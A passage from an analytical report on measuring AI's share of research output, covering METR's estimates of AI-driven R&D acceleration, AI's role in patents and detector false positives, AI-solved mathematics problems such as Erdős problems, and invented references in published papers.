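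That interval reflects only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the increase was 1.4-fold. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

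Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased internal models do not fit that account, and the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but considers this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's calculation from lines of code gives nearly the same number, but this could be a coincidence because it covers an earlier period and depends on a guess about how researchers spend their time.

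Readers cannot check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers cannot judge whether it chose the right ones.

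The public version of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from August 2026, omitted details that could change how readers understood its estimate of AI's effect on research speed. It said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

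Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but the choice between them mattered because Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration was a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

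## Patents: why no reliable share exists

Patents are a standard measure of new technology, but nobody seems to have published a sound estimate of AI's share of them. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time. The application names the inventors, describes the invention and ends with numbered sentences, called claims, that define what the patent covers.

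"AI patents" usually means patents about AI. They are often counted in families, which are groups of applications for the same invention, often in several countries. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, reports more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, about 8.7% of which concern generative AI. This figure does not measure what AI produces, because people could have invented and written up everything in it without AI's help. Researchers would need to know how many applications AI drafted and how many inventions it conceived. These numbers can differ widely, because an engineer may invent a valve and have AI write the application, or an attorney may write, without AI, the application for a molecule that AI proposed.

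### AI cannot be an inventor

The developer Stephen Thaler named an AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container and applied for patents in several countries. In 2022 a US appeals court ruled against him because US law defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023, and Japan's has also done so, according to the French news report *L'IA ne peut pas être mentionnée comme inventeur*. In these countries, a count of the inventors named on patents would put AI's share at practically zero, however much AI invents.

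The US court did not decide how patent law applies when a person invents something with AI's help. The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has since given two different answers.

In its February 2024 guidance, the USPTO (2024) required a person to make a "significant contribution" to the invention. It borrowed the test from courts, which use it to decide which members of a team count as joint inventors. The person had to contribute significantly to the invention's conception, the contribution had to matter relative to the whole invention, and explaining well-known ideas was not enough. WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) points out that every claim needed a human inventor, so a claim that came entirely from AI did not qualify even if a person had shaped all the others.

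The office replaced this guidance in November 2025. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) keeps the joint-inventor test only for cases involving more than one person. AI is not a person, so the test does not apply to someone who works alone with AI. That person must have conceived the invention, which means having formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Under the guidance, AI is a tool, like laboratory equipment, even if it generates ideas.

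Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for molecules that block a certain protein. It proposes 50, the chemist makes and tests them all, and one works. Under the 2024 guidance, making and testing a molecule designed by AI would not normally have made the chemist an inventor. Under the 2025 guidance, the test is whether the chemist had a specific, settled idea of that molecule, and it is unclear whether reading the AI's list counts as forming that idea.

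Lawyers disagree about which version is stricter. Barnes & Thornburg's *All AI Patent Assistance Is Not Created Equal* argues that the new one is stricter when AI works with little direction. Rich and Borella (2025) see no change in the law, only a new administration that wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents. The dispute matters little for measurement because both versions test what the person contributed, and AI may still have produced most of the content of a patent that passes either test.

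### What applicants have to tell the patent office

Most journals ask authors to declare AI use, but US patent applicants have no general duty to report it, whether they used AI to draft the application or to make the invention. Under the US patent office's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (2024), they must report it only if the office asks or if it affects whether they can get the patent. The guidance gives the example of an applicant who knows that no person contributed significantly to one of the claims. The office has since dropped the significant-contribution test, so the equivalent today would presumably be a claim that no person conceived.

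Whoever files a document must review and sign it, and trusting an AI tool to be accurate does not count as a review. But every application is signed, so signatures cannot show which applicants read the text closely, and examiners may not notice when an applicant hasn't. Stanford University's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which three AI tools wrote up four technologies in fluid dynamics, two of them hypothetical. The tools produced credible but wrong or speculative descriptions of the hypothetical ones. Even so, the AI-written descriptions were often good enough to satisfy examiners' current level of scrutiny, according to Stanford Law School. The tools date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

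Applicants have a strong reason not to disclose AI's part in an invention. If they list an AI system as an inventor, the USPTO tells its examiners to reject every claim. If they name only people but state that AI conceived the invention, they admit that the named inventors did not invent it. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026) explains that hiding AI's role is also risky, because a competitor who discovers it later could have a court invalidate the patent. The safest course is to keep good evidence of what people did. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends this and advises against naming AI systems in application materials.

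Disclosing AI help does not always draw an objection from the patent office. *Patenting an AI-Generated Infringement Detector* describes an experiment in which the applicant told the office what ChatGPT had done. The examiner did not object to this disclosure but rejected the application on other grounds, including obviousness. This is a single case, and an applicant with a valuable drug to protect has much more to lose.

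Patent offices do little to check who invented what. The USPTO presumes that the people named are the true inventors. The European Patent Office checks that the named inventor is a human being but does not verify that it is the right person, according to Shchetynin and colleagues. In most countries, applicants don't have to explain how they arrived at an invention.

### Why detectors fail on patent claims

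Patent attorneys certainly use AI to draft applications, but the evidence below does not show how many applications AI drafts. In summer 2025, attorneys could choose between several dozen drafting tools. *Beyond the blank page*, published in epi Information, a journal for European patent attorneys, calls drafting the prime example of how the profession uses language models. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* cites current and former lawyers for Google and Meta who say experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests.

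Running AI-text detectors on patent applications would not give a reliable share, because the detectors flag too much human writing as AI-generated. In *The Perplexity Trap*, Banerjee (2026) tested three open-source detectors on 500 granted European telecom patents and 500 counterparts that a language model wrote in response to five kinds of prompt. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3%, 78.3% and 80.5% of the human-written claims. Larger models on more powerful hardware did not solve the problem. For patents on medicines, organic chemistry and wind turbines, the average false positive rate was 84.6%.

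Banerjee blames patent law. These detectors look for predictable wording, and European law requires claims to be clear and concise, so attorneys write in short, standard phrases that a language model can easily predict.

Banerjee also built a simple classifier from seven measures of linguistic complexity. It was right 74.0% of the time and wrongly flagged 28.1% of human text. If the test contained equal amounts of human and AI text, it must have caught about 76% of the AI text. Suppose the classifier flags 40% of recent claims. The equation for the true share then gives

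β = (0.40 − 0.281) / (0.761 − 0.281) ≈ 0.25

so AI wrote about 25% of them. If the false positive rate on those claims were five points higher, the answer would be 16%, and if it were five points lower, 32%. Errors of that size are likely when wording differs so much between technical fields.

The best commercial detectors might do much better, but Banerjee did not test one. Patent offices hold millions of applications from before ChatGPT, which could serve as a control. *A statistical approach of distinguishing patent abstracts written by human* (2026) compared 500 Taiwanese abstracts filed in 2020 with text from ChatGPT. It found statistical differences but says they are not universal, and it does not estimate how much recent text comes from AI.

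Marker words could also mislead, because attorneys work from templates and a single decision can change the wording of thousands of applications at once. If a firm that drafts 5% of all applications adds "additionally" to its standard opening, the share of applications containing the word could rise by up to five percentage points without any use of AI. Applicants also reuse text. A follow-up application filed in 2026 may repeat a description that somebody wrote in 2019, and a scan would correctly classify that description as human-written even if AI wrote all the new claims.

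Recent text is also hard to get. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after its first filing date, so in December 2026 researchers can generally read only applications first filed by about June 2025. Even with a perfect detector, they could not yet measure how attorneys have used the stronger models released since then.

### A surge of amateur filings in Australia

Patent offices publish the number of filings much sooner than their text. In Australia, a provisional application costs A$100 and gives the applicant 12 months to decide whether to file a full one. The patent office does not examine provisional applications. IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026) reports that provisional filings rose by 58.1% in 2025, from 4,343 to 6,867. The proportion of applicants who filed without an attorney rose from 27% to 52%, and 63% had never applied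 for a patent before.

*Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025), an article on the patent blog Patentology, counts these filings by who submitted them. In the first ten months of 2025, people and companies without an attorney filed 2,563 provisional applications, compared with an average of 934 in the same months of the previous five years. Attorneys filed 2,416, slightly fewer than usual. Patentology found no plausible cause except cheap generative AI. IP Australia says only that the pattern is consistent with AI making it cheaper to draft and search. South Africa has seen a similar surge, which Mondaq's *The Rise of the DIY Patent* also links to chatbots.

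One could treat the earlier average as a baseline, as researchers do with word frequencies. The excess is 1,629 applications. If AI drafted all of these and no others, its share of the 4,979 applications from attorneys and self-filers would be 33%. But AI probably drafted many of the others too, since attorneys use it and people who would have filed anyway can use it. Some of the extra applicants may also have written their own text after a chatbot encouraged them to apply.

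The surge also has little to do with the patents that companies rely on. Self-filers submitted only 559 of the 22,420 standard applications in those ten months. In 2017, Patentology found that more than 90% of self-filed provisional applications led to nothing further. Patent offices generally do not publish provisional applications that lapse, so researchers may never read most of this text.

The filing numbers also don't show whether AI wrote up people's ideas or supplied them. Some filing patterns hint that it may have supplied some. One individual filed 48 provisional applications in ten months, and the most active individuals mostly covered a mix of subjects such as AI, quantum technology and energy. A company can also use AI to surround one invention with many applications. If a person writes one application for their own invention and AI writes nine variations on it, AI has drafted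 90% of the applications even though the original idea came from a person.

### What development records can show

To find inventions that AI conceived, researchers would have to look at how inventions were made. A drug company's records might include the prompts its chemists typed, the molecules a model proposed and the laboratory's notes on each one. If these were dated, an outsider could see whether a molecule first appeared in the model's output or in a chemist's notebook, and how much people changed it afterwards.

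Such records are good evidence of AI's part in a particular drug or material, but they would be incomplete. A chemist may have had the decisive idea before typing the prompt, or may have picked one molecule out of thousands for reasons that nobody wrote down. Companies also have an incentive to describe the same work differently to different audiences. Investors may like to hear that AI designed a drug, but a patent requires that a person conceived it.

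Well-documented successes could not establish a share either. Suppose ten companies each publish the history of an AI-designed drug. Readers would learn that AI can design drugs, but not whether it conceived 1% or 30% of the drugs patented that year, because companies that used AI without disclosing it, or didn't use it at all, would not have published such histories.

Lawsuits may bring some records into the open. *Privilege, Discovery, and Litigation Risks In Enforcing AI-Drafted Patents* (Riccio and Rota, 2026) suggests ways for lawyers to obtain evidence of AI use from a patent's owner. But companies mostly fight over valuable patents, so the cases would not be a representative sample. There is also very little case law so far on how much a person must contribute to an invention, so Shchetynin and colleagues propose that companies, patent offices and universities create test cases.

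### The MIT paper on AI and patent filings

For about six months, one study seemed to provide the missing evidence from inside a company. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT doctoral student in economics, posted a paper about a US company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data*, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations than teams without it. *Nature* covered the findings, and researchers discussed them widely before any journal had accepted the paper.

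The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledged in a footnote, came to doubt it and alerted MIT, which began a confidential review in February 2025. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in "the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted the journal that was considering it. Acemoglu and Autor said nobody should rely on the paper's findings.

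Even with sound data, the 39% rise in patent filings would not have shown what share of inventions AI produced, because filings would also have risen if the tool had only saved researchers time that they then spent on their own ideas. MIT has not explained what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy. Its decision to disown the paper is not evidence that AI has no effect on patent filings.

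## Mathematics: counting solved problems instead of text

Patents rarely show whether a person or an AI had the idea. Researchers have a better chance of finding out in mathematics, because they can count results instead of text. They fix a list of open problems in advance and then record who or what solved each one.

Such a list yields two percentages. Suppose it has 100 problems, AI tries them all and solves nine, and people working without AI solve three others. AI's success rate is 9%, but its share of the solved problems is 75%. Only the second percentage measures AI's output relative to people's, as the shares for papers and code do.

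### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

In the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

The count of 32 solved problems does not by itself give AI's share of them. djbinder describes the recent solutions as found "either by AIs or by humans with heavy AI assistance", which groups AI-generated and AI-assisted proofs together. The earlier record can serve as a baseline. At the earlier rate of four a year, people would have solved two of the problems in six months, so the other 30, or 94%, would be due to AI. Doubling that baseline would still leave 88%. Estimates from marker words are much more sensitive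 to the baseline because the excess they measure is small. The calculation from solved problems still can't show whether AI found a particular proof alone, or whether a mathematician would soon have found it anyway.

Ranking problems by how often papers mention them makes it hard to pick problems just because AI solved them, as long as the ranking counts only papers written before the solutions. A famous solution prompts many new papers, and counting those would move the solved problem up the list.

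djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can look for by trial and error. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report nearly the same proportion, 21%, for a large collection of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. The two samples probably overlap, so this is only weak confirmation.

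### What counts as one result

A count of mathematical results also depends on the unit chosen. OpenAI's collection contains 719 manuscripts, which OpenAI groups into 372 results because several manuscripts may prove the same theorem or draw consequences from it. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the results, or about 234, as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The collection could therefore add 719, 372 or about 234 to a count of AI's output.

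*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that neither the manuscripts nor the results in OpenAI's catalogue give a proper success rate, because OpenAI selected and combined the outputs. The 372 results therefore don't show that the model solved 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed to it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids most of these difficulties by using a fixed list of 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting. By 29 October, 17 of them (25%) had been solved. Epoch AI lists every solution that it knows of, whether or not AI was involved, and OpenAI's release alone contained many of these solutions. A count of new results should include only the first solution to each problem,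 because later models may have been trained on the published proof.

Even here, one discovery can count three times. One famous problem is to find how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The list contains a separate conjecture for each of the three possible answers. Finding the right number would settle all three and raise the share of solved problems by more than four percentage points.

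An older study, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., May 2026), tested AI on a broader selection of problems. It reports that its best AI agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Calculating AI's share of new solutions would also require knowing what people solved in the same period.

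### How the Erdős register grades AI's part

At the end of October 2025, Bloom's website listed 1,105 Erdős problems, 685 of them marked open. Some of the open problems already had solutions that most mathematicians had forgotten. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the website did not mark as solved. AI tools later helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly through literature search, according to Scientific American.

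An old solution that AI finds is useful, but it isn't new mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao started a public register that separates the two and grades how much people contributed. *From Solvers to Research* counted its entries, which run to 30 June 2026:

| Category | What it means | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | No significant human part, and no comparable earlier work found | 61 |
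| AI alongside literature | No significant human part, but comparable work turned up afterwards | 25 |
| AI building on literature | No significant human part, with comparable work known beforehand | 38 |
| Human-AI collaboration | People had a significant part | 132 |
| Literature search | AI helped to look for existing work | 84 |
| Formalization | A version of a proof or result that a computer can check | 185 |
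| Rewriting or computation | Help with the text or with calculations | 13 |

The first four categories contain 256 entries. People had no significant part in 124 of them (48%), but only 61 of those 124 (24% of the 256) also lack comparable earlier work. These are shares of the AI contributions that volunteers recorded, not of all new solutions to Erdős problems. The entries include partial, incorrect and unverified solutions. Updates to the register stopped before the largest wave of results, so it doesn't show how the mix has changed since.

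A grade can change when someone finds an older paper. In a study by Feng and colleagues, described in the same survey, an AI system and human experts went through 700 Erdős problems marked open. They classed 13 as resolved, but eight of these had earlier published solutions and only five seemed to be new. Counting all 13 as AI discoveries would have inflated the count by a factor of 2.6.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) shows how much work it can take to grade a single solution. Some people mistakenly believed that the AI solution relied on a mathematician's observation, but Tao vouched for the AI's independence. A forum participant, KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved, then searched the literature and found none for this one. Problem 728 became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognised as solved by AI alone, though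 nobody can rule out an earlier solution.

### Who solved the invariant subspace problem

If you rotate a ball about an axis, every point on the axis stays on it. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The problem is to determine whether every bounded linear operator (a rule that moves points without stretching distances beyond a fixed factor) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

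In December 2026 Anthropic proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. The proof is five pages long (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, a Russian news report). Anthropic also released a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a program can check every step.

Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) makes it possible to assign most of the roles:

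| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Posed the question | Mathematicians, decades earlier |
| Chose it as a target for AI | Not included in the published credits that the audit describes |
| Found the argument | An internal Claude research model |
| Read and confirmed it, improved the presentation | Anthropic's researchers |
| Checked every step | Three separate proof checkers, in the audit's own run |
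| Compared the formal statement with the original problem | The audit |
| Explained the construction to other mathematicians | Cătălin Badea |

Under the Erdős register's rules, this would probably count as AI standalone, since people checked and polished an argument they had not found. But if a researcher chose the problem because a particular approach looked promising, that choice could have been a significant contribution. The prompts would show whether this happened.

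Other cases are less clear. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old question about prime numbers. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as saying he discovered the proof "working with Claude". That wording suggests collaboration, but it doesn't show whether Alpöge supplied the main idea or mostly chose what Claude should try next, and a count of solved problems doesn't capture that difference either.

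### What a computer-checked proof settles

A proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms, so readers don't have to trust the author or judge thousands of steps themselves. This is particularly useful for the invariant subspace problem, because two preprints from 2023 reached the opposite answer. The audit ran the proof through three checkers, so a fault in one of them would probably have been noticed. It also found no missing steps and no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

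Errors are more likely to survive in proofs that no computer has checked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after its October release because they shared a sign error that invalidated part of the argument. Only 42% of the results in that release came with a complete Lean proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces. If Anthropic's formal statement had used "Banach" instead of "Hilbert", the proof could have passed every checker without answering the open question.

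The word "closed" is just as important, because Anthropic's theorem would be false without it. Applying the operator T repeatedly to any nonzero point x gives the sequence x, Tx, T²x and so on. The finite linear combinations of these points always form an invariant subspace smaller than the whole space, but it need not be closed.

A formal statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so people can check the statement even when they cannot read the proof. For 17 of the problems in its Erdős list, Epoch AI used an automated pipeline to write the formal statements, and Bloom reviewed each one. The checking program then accepts only a proof of exactly that statement or its negation. By contrast, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's October collection matched the original problems when Leech and colleagues wrote about it four days later.

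Checking a proof also doesn't show that anyone understands it. The five-page invariant subspace proof is short enough to study, and Badea has published a step-by-step explanation. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took up more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge announced it with millions of lines of Lean code but no written paper. Reading it full time at ten pages an hour would take a person more than 12 years.

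Correct proofs can be hard to follow even when they are short. In October 2026, the organisers of a test called First Proof gave five AI systems ten research problems whose solutions the contributing mathematicians had kept private. *From Solvers to Research* reports that expert referees judged the best system, ProofCouncil, to have solved nine of the ten, allowing for small, easily corrected errors. It received full marks for exposition on only four.

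Mathematicians use the ideas in one proof to make further discoveries. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that they could do all sorts of new things with OpenAI's 372 results once they understood them, and sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central. Aaronson notes that the alternative is to let AI do the understanding as well. A count of solved problems would be the same whether people or AI understood the results.

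### How far a count of solved problems can be trusted

The main advantage of counting solved problems over text-based estimates is that rewording a paper can change its detector score but not whether it solves an open problem. AI's contribution is easier to misrepresent, because outsiders mostly rely on the finder's account of it. A company benefits if its model appears to have worked alone, while a mathematician may prefer to describe the model as an assistant. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance people gave the model on the others.

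The result also depends on which list researchers choose. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. OpenAI's release included results on 90 of those 500 problems, or 18%, though some results cover only special cases. The list also has to stay fixed, because if an editor replaces solved problems with open ones, a researcher who counts only the current edition will find almost no solved problems.

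Choosing examples after the fact is riskier still. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected 50 open problems that papers with substantial AI use report as fully resolved, 14 of them connected with Erdős, but cautions that this is not a definitive count. The sample excludes problems that people solved without AI, so it cannot be used to calculate AI's share. The many Erdős problems may also reflect where people chose to use AI more than what it does best. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) called these problems the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes, and anyone who wants to test a new model can find hundreds of them on one website.

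Lists of famous problems leave out most of what mathematicians do, including proving routine lemmas, writing new definitions and asking new questions. Even if AI was responsible for nearly all of the 32 solutions in djbinder's count, its share of the year's theorems could be small or large. Scanning the text of papers does not settle this, because the detector that flagged 0.7% of mathematics papers may fail on mathematical prose.

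The method would be hard to use in experimental science. Researchers could put "Does this drug slow Alzheimer's disease?" on a list, but no program could confirm the answer. Confirming it would take years of trials, and a second trial might contradict the first. If AI proposed the molecule, chemists altered it, and doctors ran the trial, there would also be no obvious rule for deciding who had solved the problem.

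## References to works that do not exist: a trace of unchecked text

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder, in which 55% of the references GPT-3.5 gave were invented, as were 18% of GPT-4's. Those models are long out of date, but invented references still appear in published papers.

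An extra "crucial" may show that AI had a part in a text, but it doesn't show whether the author checked every sentence afterwards. When an invented reference appears in print, the author, the reviewers and the editor almost certainly never looked it up, because they would have found that the work does not exist. Holzwarth and colleagues see the rise in such references as a sign that scientists sometimes fail to review what AI writes for them.

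References to works that do not exist do not prove that people check less than they used to. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 94 researchers, of whom 39 said they copy reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 23 said they do not check references thoroughly. Reviewers may never have checked thoroughly, but this did less harm before AI because authors usually had to find a paper before they could cite it.

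### How researchers find invented references

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three language processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They worked in four steps:

1. Software extracted 741,656 references from the PDFs and separated each into its title, authors and other parts.
2. The researchers kept the references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference, and searched for their titles in four databases.
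3. They gave each near match a similarity score, which is 1 minus the number of single-character changes divided by the length of the longer title. "Deep leaning" differs from "Deep learning" by one character in 13, so it scores 0.92. Anything from 0.9 upwards passed as a match, which left 4,104 suspicious references in 2,950 papers.
4. They looked for the suspicious works by hand. A reference counted as invented if they found no such work, or only a similar one that differed in at least two respects, such as title and authors.

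One study confirmed an invented reference in 295 papers, a tenth of those with a suspicious reference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed a smaller share, 30 of 464 candidates. A count that includes unconfirmed cases can therefore be far too high.

### Misprints, missing records and faulty software

Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references from eight AI and computer security conferences. Their software flagged 2,530, and 16 people spent about a month going through them. More than half were real works, and another fifth were websites or other non-academic sources. Of the remaining 739, 603 were references that nobody could trace, and 136 were references that had serious errors but matched real works. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, possibly because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it. Some of the untraceable works may exist but be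 closed to the public.

Faulty references also appeared before ChatGPT. In the same study, 0.85% of papers from 2020 had at least one confirmed faulty reference, as did 0.76% from 2021 and 0.96% from 2022. The rate stayed below 1% until 2024 and then rose to 1.61% in 2025. So about half of the 2025 rate would be expected even without AI.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how badly an automatic count can go wrong. The first version reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. For the second version, İlter read the references from the papers' source files instead of from PDFs, and found that 13 of 9,012 were invented, or 0.14%. None of the references flagged by the original software were among them. The software had often attached stray text to valid identifiers, which made working links look broken.

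Software can also miss invented references. Nine of the 13 invented references combined parts of real works, and two of those nine gave the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. A program that only checks whether the arXiv number exists would have accepted both.

### Biomedical papers and preprints

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* on their search for invented references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, the archive of biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software compared each cited title with the work listed under the reference's identification number. When the two did not match, it searched four databases for the title. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers.

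Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 had fabricated references in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 over the first seven weeks of 2026. The data begin in January 2023, so there is no baseline from before ChatGPT. The 2023 rate is a fair substitute, because papers take months to publish and the researchers expected AI-assisted ones to appear mainly from mid-2024. Even if AI had nothing to do with the 2023 cases, that rate would account for only a tenth of the rate in early 2026. Some of the rise may come from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality papers.

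Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do have an earlier baseline in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They analysed 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, taken from PubMed Central and three preprint archives. A title search matched 95.1% of the references. After they removed non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, 1.54% remained unmatched, and they searched Google Scholar for those.

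They estimated how many of the remaining references were invented without judging each one. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as the normal rate of misprints, unindexed works and software errors, and counted only the excess as invented, as in the excess-word method. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on the biology archive bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

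Both studies date the sharpest rise to mid-2024, but they disagree about its size. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years. HealthDay (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references without a PubMed number. A work that does not exist has no such number of its own, so they probably left out most invented references. The higher estimate would include some real works if authors now cite more works that databases have not yet indexed.

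Zhao and colleagues also tested whether journals catch the errors. They checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the published papers that Topaz and colleagues identified, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*.

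### Accepted papers at AI conferences

The most widely reported conference count comes from GPTZero, a company that offers tools for detecting AI text and checking references. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers and listed 100 invented references in about 50 of them. One paper has two references whose first author is "Firstname Lastname", so it is hard to believe that anyone read its reference list. The company benefits from finding many errors, but it published the list, so readers can check each entry. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the same 100 references, so it is not an independent count.

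*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a much higher rate, with at least two likely invented references in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers. Its definition of an invented reference includes real works cited with a substantially wrong list of authors.

| Count | Papers from 2025 | What a paper needs to count | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues (GPTZero) | NeurIPS | One invented reference, confirmed by hand | 1.1% |
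| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS | Two likely invented references | About 5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences | One untraceable or seriously wrong reference, confirmed by hand | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | One invented reference, confirmed by hand | 2.59% |

The counts also differ for computer security. Russinovich and colleagues give the same rate of one in twenty for the 2025 USENIX Security conference. Xu and colleagues found only ten papers with a confirmed faulty reference that year across four security conferences, including USENIX Security. They compared only titles, so they would have missed references whose only error was in the author list. This may explain much of the gap, but confirming it would require comparing the two sets of flagged references.

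The rise in invented references is clearer than their overall frequency. Sakai and colleagues used the same method for both years and found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that the number of invented references at SIGCSE, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

### From invented references to unchecked papers

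The *Lancet* figures can be turned into a minimum number of papers with unchecked content. The software was right about 91% of the time, so about 364 of the 4,046 flagged references are probably not invented. At worst, each of these is the only flagged reference in its paper. Removing those papers leaves

2,810 − 364 = 2,446

papers with at least one invented reference. There is no need to subtract a baseline, because a reference that a person made up also went unchecked. The baseline matters only for estimating how many of these references came from AI.

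These 2,446 papers are about 0.1% of the total, but the true number with unchecked AI text must be much higher. An unchecked passage enters the count only if it contains references and at least one of them is invented. Suppose a passage has k references and the model invents each one with probability h. The chance that the passage contains at least one invented reference is

d = 1 − (1 − h)^k

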